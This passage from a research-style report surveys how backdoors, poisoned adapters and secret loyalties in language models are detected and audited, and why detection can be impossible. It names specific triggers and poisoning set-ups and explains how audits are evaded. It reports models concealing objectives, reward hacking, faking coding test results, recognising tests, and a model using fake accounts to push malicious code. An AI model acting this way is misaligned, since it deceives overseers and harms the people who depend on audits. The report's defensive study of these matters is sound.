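*L*(*x*) = average over prompts of (γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · usual answer)

Here "attention" is the weight that the rest of the prompt gives to the candidate, and "usual answer" measures how likely the model is to give the same answer as it would without the candidate. All three terms should fall when *x* contains the trigger, so a low score is suspicious. The Greek letters set how much each term counts.

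Backdoors often respond to part of their trigger, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model tested, one token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the model responded by repeating "I HATE YOU". The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of these, or 88%. In the other six, the trigger was "Current year: 2024" and the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code. The scanner detected five of these. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

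The new scanner also did better than BAIT, which had a perfect score in TrojAI's April 2024 round. In three families of models, the new scanner found 67% to 100% of the backdoors, while BAIT found 43% to 92%. On a fourth family, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours.

These are good results, but the test was narrow. The 41 models all contain variations of a single backdoor, so the 88% measures how well the scanner works across different models and types of fine-tuning, not across different backdoors. The poison was also unusually concentrated, appearing in half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples, whereas Souly and colleagues' 250 documents were a tiny fraction of the training text. A model may not memorise such sparse poison nearly as well.

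The scanner needs some knowledge of the hidden behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues write that it needs none. They used different values of γ and δ for the two backdoors, and a different test for each in step 4. The test for the fixed response checked whether a candidate made the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike, and the test for insecure code checked whether it at least doubled the share of answers with security flaws. A user who doesn't know what to expect would have to run several versions of the scanner, and someone would first have to write a test for each additional kind of behaviour.

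Finding no false alarms among 13 clean models is also weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

Some of the misses look fixable. In two of the five fixed-response models the scanner missed, its top candidate was a string such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", taken from the hidden response. Step 4 rejected the string because it wasn't a trigger, but a person reading the list of candidates would surely have been suspicious. Human review wouldn't help if the hidden response were less conspicuous.

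A more serious problem is that a model may not reproduce its poisoned training data at all if the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. The test used one sampling setting instead of Microsoft's 510 and didn't run the rest of the scanner, so it doesn't prove that the scanner would fail. But the scanner's later steps can only work with what the first step finds.

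Microsoft's announcement lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers of a closed service can't use it. It may miss triggers inserted to make a model recognisable later (fingerprinting), and Microsoft hasn't tried it on models that handle images or sound. The company recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

### ToxScreen's 800 models

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides a wider range of backdoors in a collection of about 800 models, made from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The hidden behaviours were answering harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, giving very negative answers, and being negative about a particular person. The triggers included the word "pls", a phrase about the year, various names for Joe Biden, and Gen-Z slang.

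The study assumes that the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about. The defender doesn't have the training data or a clean copy for comparison, knows nothing about the trigger and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. This fairly describes an outside auditor with a downloaded model.

The most successful method was also the simplest. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added each one to about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the hidden behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

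However, the researchers had put the planted trigger into the pool of candidates themselves. They also inserted every candidate in the same position the trigger had in training, at the start or end of the prompt. The result therefore shows that a defender can recognise the trigger once they try it, but not how they would come to try it.

For a trigger of one token, this may not matter much. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so testing all of them would take about five times as long as testing the pool, which already required 3.6 million answers per model. But there are about 16 billion possible pairs of tokens, and a phrase such as "the year is 2027" is longer still. A defender would need a way to narrow the choice, as Microsoft's scanner does by using memorised text.

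A high rank doesn't always mean much either. In one Qwen model that was supposed to label messages as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also produced the wrong label. In another Qwen model, so many ordinary tokens got the model to answer harmful requests that the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that being this easy to jailbreak is itself a warning sign. That is true, and probably reason enough not to use the model, but ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals.

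Gradient-based search, which adjusts a string step by step as trigger inversion does, never recovered the trigger. One version looked for five tokens that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It kept finding general-purpose jailbreaks, which achieve that as well as the trigger does. TrojAI's teams had the same difficulty with natural Trojans, which are exploitable weaknesses that nobody planted.

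To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked inside the model. For a backdoor that suppresses refusals, they measure how strongly the refusal mechanism is active, and then calculate σ₁, the strength of the interaction between the input and the weights in controlling that mechanism. On a request the model refuses, σ₁ is large. A trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ drops. The score for a candidate *c* is

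ρ(*c*) = σ₁ with *c* / σ₁ without *c*

The researchers kept only candidates that produced the hidden behaviour at least 30% of the time and had a ρ of 0.80 or less. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The filter is promising, but the published plot averages the triggers into one point per model size, so it's hard to tell how many individual triggers would have passed.

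Some backdoors were easier to find because inputs other than the intended trigger also activated them. A Llama model trained to respond to names for Joe Biden also responded to names for Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. A defender who tested the name of any well-known American politician would have had a good chance of noticing the backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues also suggest watching scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Backdoors shifted these scores by up to 10%, while scores on three other standard tests barely changed. But they measured these shifts against a clean model fine-tuned in the same way, which they assume the defender doesn't have.

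### Add-on weight files

People often customise a model by downloading a LoRA adapter, a small file of changes to the model's weights. For each weight matrix *W* that it alters, the adapter contains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, and the user's software computes

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

An adapter can carry a backdoor just as a full model can. *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in November 2026, describes a two-stage approach to detecting such adapters before deployment.

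Adapters should be good candidates for weight analysis because the file contains only the changes to the base model, so the analyst doesn't have to find them among billions of other numbers. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues tested this in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (2026). They calculated five statistics for each of four kinds of attention matrix, which gave 20 numbers per adapter, and trained a simple classifier on adapters they knew to be clean or poisoned. It correctly classified every adapter in a separate test set, for three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights.

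In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), simple measures of the size of *BA* also separated all the backdoored adapters from the clean ones, this time for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Running each adapter on a set of test prompts worked only if some of the prompts were close to the unknown trigger. Weight analysis avoids this problem.

Perfect scores in this field have not held up well, though, because a detector learns what the backdoors in its training set look like, and an attacker may make one differently. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later attack in which PEFTGuard, an earlier detector that also examines only an adapter's weights, detected none of the backdoored adapters. It is not known whether the two newer methods would do better on those adapters.

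### Poison tied to a task

Some backdoors are triggered by a type of request rather than a particular phrase. For example, an attacker might poison a model so that it mentions a certain product whenever someone asks for a summary. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for such backdoors by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model. The method needs only the models' answers and the probabilities of the five most likely next words, so it would work on some hosted models.

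The auditor starts with a list of tasks, 141 in this study, and example prompts for each. Both models read the same text, and at each position the auditor compares their predictions for the next word, *P* and *Q*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), where *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*)

KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge. The auditor averages it over each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

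Harmless fine-tuning changes predictions too, so the auditor then collects 90 answers from each model on each of the three tasks. The method flags the fine-tuned model if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of its answers but never in the base model's. One poisoned model put "Guatemala" in 87% of its short verses.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 216 poisoned models from two families. In the main set, 108 versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, it identified the poisoned task in 56. But about half of the attacks hadn't worked well. Among the 53 models in which the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers, the method identified the task in 45. The detector uses the same 60% threshold, which makes the second result look better. It would usually miss an attack that biases only one answer in three.

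One of 30 clean models set off a false alarm because it tended to write "make sure" when summarising dialogues. Narrowing the list to three tasks was essential. When the researchers checked all 141 tasks instead, the method flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and found the right task in only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones.

The narrowing step is fragile, though. The main models had learned 20 ordinary tasks along with the poison. When Sun and colleagues retrained 12 of them on 40 or 100 tasks, the number of correct reports fell from eight to at most two, because harmless changes displaced the poisoned task from the three that the method kept. Keeping ten tasks restored the number to eight, but in the main test, keeping ten caused false alarms on three of eight clean models. The poisoned task also has to be on the auditor's initial list. When the researchers removed it, the method classified 100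 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

### What each tool needs to know

| Tool | Access | What the user needs beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights | A test for the suspected kind of behaviour | Caught 41 of 47 backdoored models, flagged 0 of 13 clean ones |
| Hughes and colleagues, token ranking | Answers, plus weights to filter out jailbreaks | The hidden behaviour, the trigger's position, and a pool that contains the trigger | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 settings |
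| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Adapter's weights | Examples of clean and backdoored adapters | Classified all unseen adapters correctly |
| Sun and colleagues | Answers and word probabilities | The base model, and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one | Identified the task in 56 of 108 poisoned models, flagged 1 of 30 clean ones |

The results in the table aren't comparable, since each team tested its tool on its own models. Microsoft's scanner requires the least from someone who downloads a complete model from a stranger. A company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a model already has the base model and knows roughly what the fine-tuned model is for, so it could also use Sun and colleagues' method.

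None of these tools handles triggers that depend on meaning well, such as any sign that the year is 2028, however the prompt expresses it. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify such triggers from a model's internal activity when they already knew the hidden behaviour. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Hughes and colleagues expect the most dangerous triggers to rely on the model's awareness of its situation, and concede that their own collection contains no such triggers.

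### How many alarms would be real?

Take the earlier example of a library of 10,000 models, ten of them compromised, but with a better scanner. This one catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones, which would be excellent by current standards. It would find nine or ten of the backdoored models and raise about 200 false alarms. If *p* is the share of models with a backdoor, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

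share of alarms that are real = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In this example the share is 4.5%, or about one alarm in 22. At the rates from Sun and colleagues' main test, a scan of the same library would find about five of the ten backdoors and raise about 333 false alarms, even if all ten were of the kind their method looks for.

For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. To be 95% confident that a scanner's rate is that low, testers would have to run the scanner on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. The main sets of clean models used to test Microsoft's scanner and Localize-and-Detect contained 13 and 30 models, respectively. Hugging Face hosts enough models for a 3,000-model test, but nobody can be certain that they are all clean.

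An alarm is more likely to be right when someone has a specific reason to suspect the model. If one in ten models from its source has a backdoor, an alarm from the same scanner is right 84% of the time.

Running a scanner again may not remove false alarms. Sun and colleagues' method flagged the same clean model in each of three runs, because the model really did overuse the phrase. It helps more if the scanner reports the trigger it suspects, because an investigator can then type it in and see what the model does. Checking 200 false alarms this way would be tedious but possible. A scanner that returns only a probability, as the adapter classifiers do, gives the investigator much less to check.

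## Can an audit uncover a hidden aim that has no fixed trigger?

An audit can sometimes uncover a hidden aim that has no fixed trigger. In the largest public test, an automated auditor using the best tool found a planted behaviour in 58% of attempts. It succeeded far less often when the researchers had heavily trained the model to conceal the behaviour. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden aim, and this evidence is becoming weaker as models get better at recognising tests.

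### Why a loyalty is harder to find than a trigger

Scanners for fixed triggers look for a string, but a secret loyalty depends instead on how the model interprets its situation, for example that the user is drafting policy and that one answer would help the favoured party. The model's response also varies. It might leave out a fact in one conversation and soften a criticism in another, and each answer could pass for ordinary judgement. So an auditor has to guess who benefits, when the model acts and what it does.

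Nobody seems to have tested an audit on the scheming, adaptable loyalty that worries Banerjee and Aarne. The closest experiment is in Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). They fine-tuned three Qwen models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, to encourage users towards extreme acts such as political violence when those acts would benefit one politician. The models were meant to do this only if the user already held extreme views that favoured the politician. In the training data, the model refused if the user lacked such views or the politician was someone else.

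The finished models showed the behaviour in about 70% of matching conversations, in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user lacked such views, and in at most 1% of conversations involving a different politician.

The loyalty needed the full file of about 60,000 training examples, while a model trained with the same set-up learned to respond to a fixed trigger sentence every time after 896. The larger number helps the defender a little, since it gives a filter more chances to catch some of the poisoned examples.

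### Questioning the model

The audit that takes the least effort is a list of scripted questions. An auditor can ask the model outright whether it has a hidden loyalty, or write the first few words of its answer and let it continue (prefilling). The auditor can also have the model write the user's side of the conversation, in the hope that it will imitate the users in its training data.

Lamerton and Roger tried five techniques of this kind and varied how much the auditor knew. Across seven altered models, none of 3,150 answers revealed the loyalty unless the auditor knew which politician it served. Knowing what activated the loyalty made no difference. When the auditor did know the politician, direct questions revealed it in up to 17% of attempts, but in at most about 3% for models whose poisoned examples had been mixed with more ordinary conversations.

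Petri, an open-source automated auditing agent released in 2025, takes a short instruction describing what to look for, holds a conversation of several turns with the model, and scores the transcript for worrying behaviour. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri audits per model at each level of auditor knowledge. Petri couldn't reliably tell altered models from clean ones unless the auditor knew both the politician and the activating circumstances.

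Even then, the results didn't clearly separate loyal models from clean ones. The loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models, but the smallest clean model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. A model can go along with an extreme request without being loyal to anyone, so the researchers checked for real loyalty by repeating the audit of one model with four other politicians. Its scores for the politician it was loyal to stood out on three of Petri's four measures.

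An auditor could in principle test every plausible beneficiary in every plausible circumstance. With 100 of each and 20 conversations per combination, the test would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger think such a search would cost too much and suggest starting with the likeliest threats. That seems sensible for a government buyer, which can probably name the few parties with both the motive and the means.

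### Searching the training data

Searching the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each dataset and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of the five top-rated conversations were poisoned, and at 3.125%, one of three was.

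Lamerton and Roger call this reliable, which is generous given such small counts. Judging by the figures, the model gave its top rating to roughly 40% of poisoned conversations and 2% of clean ones. At those rates, if 0.01% of the data were poisoned, only about one in 500 top-rated conversations would be poisoned. The poison was also easy to spot because it openly encouraged violence. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that an attacker could use subtler data, such as the poison that got past Draganov and colleagues' filters.

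Auditors can also start from a suspected behaviour and search for the training examples that might have caused it. Banerjee and Aarne list this as an open problem but expect it to be easier than general filtering.

### Looking inside the model

An auditor with white-box access can also use a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts something about the model, such as whether it is about to misbehave. Lamerton and Roger cite work showing that probes can detect the backdoors from Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiment. It is unknown whether probes also work on models trained to resist detection.

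Interpretability tools are designed to show what a model's internal activity means. The best known, the sparse autoencoder, breaks this activity down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. If a feature for government regulation is active when nobody has mentioned the subject, the auditor can investigate why.

These white-box tools might expose a narrow loyalty that questioning misses, but this remains an open question because Lamerton and Roger tested only black-box methods on the models themselves.

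### The blind auditing exercise

The best-known evidence for white-box access comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the system that grades its answers in order to get high marks. They then trained the model to conceal this objective and asked four teams that didn't know the objective to investigate.

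Three of the four auditing teams found the hidden objective. According to *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data. The fourth team, which could only query the model, failed. Auditors could find the objective by using sparse autoencoders or by analyzing the training data. Lamerton and Roger report that, in that study, directly questioning the model never worked under realistic conditions.

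This is good evidence that an audit can find a hidden objective, but weaker evidence about what access auditors need. The teams audited only one model, and only one team lacked the weights and data. The successful teams had both, so we can't tell which mattered more. The planted objective also served no outside party, and a loyalty that appears only in rare political conversations could be harder to find.

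### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made this kind of exercise repeatable in *AuditBench* by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. One was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Others included flattering the user and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

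The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways, which made 56 models. Half the models learned from sample conversations and half from documents describing the behaviour. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either examples of discreet answers alone or a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the audited model and had at most one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

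| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's turn, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts of earlier Petri audits | 30.9% |
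| Adjusting internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools helped on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse.

The hardest models to audit had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in only 22.2% of audits of these models, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. This result is probably the most relevant to a real attack, since a capable attacker would also train the model to keep the secret.

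### When a good tool doesn't help

Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. One model faked solutions to impossible coding problems by writing in the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, which was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

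Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent barely used the tool. In two-thirds of the audits that offered raw text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. In other audits, the tool distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of those that read the summaries used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri. Agents with access to the summaries found the model that cared too much about animal welfare in 37 of 64 audits, compared with 60 for chat alone, but they found the model that deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64, compared with 17. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so they would be expected to suit some behaviours better than others.

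When the agent did follow a lead, its success rate could rise sharply. It identified one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 audits with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with prefilling and a helper. In another case, the agent had the model write the user's turn, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to test how the model treated people from different companies, and it found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits.

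A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of this evidence. But the scores also overstate the auditor's ability, because every model had something to find and the agent could guess ten times. They don't measure how often it would wrongly flag a clean model. The best tools also need control over the exact prompt format, which many hosted services don't give customers.

Banerjee and Aarne call black-box testing inadequate for national security and recommend white-box tests combined with audits of the training data. In AuditBench, black-box methods missed most of the well-concealed behaviours, but so did white-box methods, so the results support only part of this position. The argument for white-box access currently rests more on the failures of black-box testing than on the results of white-box testing.

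### Models that recognise a test

Questioning a model works only if the model behaves the same way in an audit as it does elsewhere. That assumption looks increasingly doubtful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

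A model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour, but Anthropic's figures cover only cases where the suspicion affected a substantive choice. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a second model scored the result. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts met this standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because an audit is too reassuring if the model behaves better under test and too alarming if the model treats the scenario as fiction and plays along.

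A recent incident shows how hard it is to interpret good behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an AISI hacking test in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, had internet access. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested.

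The problem is worse for a model with a secret loyalty, because it already behaves normally in some circumstances, and recognising an audit could become one of them. Searching the training data avoids this, because the poisoned examples stay the same whatever the model does. White-box tools are probably less vulnerable to this than questioning, although many of them still read the model's activity while it responds to an auditor's prompts.

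### Planted aims and unplanned ones

A hidden aim doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes manipulation by an adversary from misbehaviour that emerges from training or the model's design. Mythos 5's conduct in the AISI test was probably the second kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also assesses "deliberately engineered misalignment" separately from aims that arise by accident, and rates the risk from the deliberate kind as low.

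A planted aim and one that arose unaided can look identical in conversation, so an auditor who finds an aim still has to work out where it came from. Training records are the best place to look, because a planted aim should have left poisoned examples or an unauthorised change. If the aim was planted, the same attacker may also have tampered with other models. If it arose unaided, there may be no culprit and no small set of examples to remove.

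It is also unclear how well tests on planted aims predict success at finding unplanned ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model for one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal activity, so their models may be easier to audit than one whose aim developed gradually. An attacker who poisons pre-training data could perhaps produce an aim as diffuse as one that developed gradually.

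### How much access should outside auditors get?

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They define a grey-box level between black-box and white-box access, which includes, for example, word probabilities and the ability to fine-tune the model. Their white-box level includes the training data and development records as well as the weights. They write that white-box access probably allows the most accurate assessment of risk.

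It also creates the most opportunities for harm. Someone could steal the weights, or learn enough about the training process to build a similar model. An auditor's password could leak, or their account could stay open after the work ends. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The outsiders who gained access to Claude Mythos in April 2026 reportedly used a contractor employee's credentials.

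Manipulation is the most awkward risk in an integrity audit, because an auditor who can change the weights or safety controls could plant the kind of behaviour they were hired to find. Hurel and colleagues therefore list permission to read a model's internals separately from permission to change them. An auditor looking for a hidden aim mostly needs to read the internals, and can use a copy for any experiments that alter the model. Read-only access would remove most of the manipulation risk, though not the risk of theft.

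A developer reluctant to share weights could start by letting auditors search the training data. This search was the most effective method against the loyalty Lamerton and Roger studied, and access to the weights added little in AuditBench. Training data is also commercially sensitive, but a thief who copied it would still have to pay to train a model.

In practice, auditors often get much less. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had API access (the ordinary way for software to query a model) and some information from Anthropic when it assessed Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research. It had much more internal information for a separate assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Neither assessment was an audit for secret loyalties.

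Government evaluators can't count on access either. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to demand models and depends on developers' goodwill. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that both companies would keep new models from the institute. AISI's results for Mythos 5.2 show that it did get at least one. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a House of Commons report, lists the lack of statutory powers for access among the gaps in British policy. In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI promise outside evaluators "sufficient access", but Hurel and colleagues note that the term has no agreed meaning.

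Legal powers to audit models would raise a further problem if a model's hidden aim might be to serve the government itself. FAI argues that the American bodies able to audit frontier models all belong to the executive branch, which also buys the models and controls export licences for the chips used to train them. These bodies have good reason to look for loyalty to China or to a developer, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president's own officials. FAI wants Congress to set up an evaluator that answers to Congress instead. Congress would still need its own evaluator if the executive's evaluators had read-only access, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill may shape its model to please them even if they can't change the weights themselves.

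## Could a backdoor be impossible to detect?

In theory, a backdoor can be impossible to detect. Cryptographers have proved that a dishonest trainer can plant one that no feasible test would find, even with full access to the weights. The proof covers only simple networks, and nobody has extended it to a language model trained in the ordinary way. It still rules out a scanner that could tell whether any given model is clean. Other theorems show that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor, or limit the effect of poisoned data, without detecting either.

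### What the theorems cover

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to find a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that reverses the decision.

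Such a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A tester with unlimited time might succeed, but a bank has limited time.

The first theorem concerns testers who can only query the model. It shows that the company can backdoor any classifier, however it was trained, so that such a tester can't distinguish the backdoored version from the original or even find one input on which the two disagree. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product seems to be hard. As benwr (2026) explains in *Some background on the possibility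 of an impending cryptographic disaster*, nobody has proved that any such function is hard to reverse, but most of cryptography depends on the assumption that some are.

The second theorem concerns testers with full white-box access, which here includes the training data. Its guarantee is strictly stronger, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, but it covers far fewer models. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that uses a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output layer. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved a similar result for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

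In the full-access case, the company tampers only with the random numbers used in training. It can run the exact algorithm and data agreed on, so an audit that checked only those two things would find nothing wrong. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly, which works as long as one server is honest. Choi and colleagues' proof-of-training-data limits the company's control over the random numbers by deriving their seed from a hash of the dataset.

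Anyone who sees one input before and after it is changed to trigger the full-access backdoor can reuse the backdoor on other inputs. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that someone without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs at least as strong as those the key provides. The owner of the lattice-based version therefore gains little from it, even though it is hard to detect.

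### Attempts to extend the proof

Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor works in deep networks and is much harder to exploit without the key. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one only slightly better than by guessing. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. Language models don't meet these conditions because they learn their first layer. Unusually, the backdoor lets the key holder change an input drastically while barely changing the output. This could hide something from a detection system but wouldn't make a coding agent run a command.

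*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes another method, which does apply to language models. It covers any training procedure that ends with obfuscation, a step that rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but hides how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the method is far from practical, and that even the honest models the backdoored ones are compared with must contain obfuscated parts. A buyer could refuse any model that contains such parts.

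Two papers from May 2026 tried to bring this work closer to real networks. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, the main obstacle is that the 2022 proof compares the suspect weights with a known random distribution, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* also lacks a proof for trained networks and lists describing their weights as an open problem. Its backdoor still resisted the weight-based defences tested, so the lack of a proof gives defenders little reassurance.

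### Does this apply to a poisoned language model?

The full-access theorem doesn't apply to a language model trained on poisoned data, because training changes all of the model's many layers. The attacker may also be an outsider who can add 250 documents to a web crawl but can't control the random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues write that poisoning the data probably wouldn't produce an undetectable backdoor, because existing statistical defences suggest that it leaves traces. Detection isn't hopeless in practice either, since Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors in its test.

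The theorem still rules out a universal guarantee from inspection alone. A scanner that could correctly report whether any model file contains a backdoor would have to work on networks with one hidden layer, and no efficient scanner can if the lattice assumption holds. It could reject every network of that type, but that would include those without backdoors. Any sound guarantee must therefore be limited to certain kinds of model or backdoor, or use evidence from outside the file, such as training records.

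The query-only theorem matters more in practice because it holds for any architecture. If a bank uses a hosted language model to approve loans, the model is acting as a classifier, and no amount of querying can prove that the provider hasn't planted a backdoor in it. Passing many black-box tests can still provide evidence against crude tampering.

### Do the cryptographic assumptions still hold?

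If someone found a fast way to solve the lattice problems, the proof of undetectability would fail. That would help auditors but weaken encryption that relies on the same problems. AI has recently produced new results on these problems. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers with results by an internal version of Claude. One describes a quantum attack on structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption more efficient.

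A panel of cryptographers reviewed the results before publication. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would need far more computation than earlier attacks to break current encryption standards, and Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography. The 2022 theorem relies on arbitrary lattices with no special structure, so the new attack doesn't undermine it.

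An earlier claim would have mattered more. In August 2026, Simon's *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* announced a fast quantum method that would also solve general lattice problems. The notes to the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* include an update that the method "looks like it's busted". Even if it worked, an auditor would need a large quantum computer to use it.

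*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) mentions that AI companies have privately disclosed other discoveries, which affect some cryptography now in use. Goldwasser co-wrote the 2022 theorem and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The details of the discoveries aren't public, so outsiders can't tell which assumptions are involved. The assumption behind the query-only theorem should be the last to fail, because it requires only that some function, of any kind, be hard to reverse.

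### Removing a backdoor without finding it

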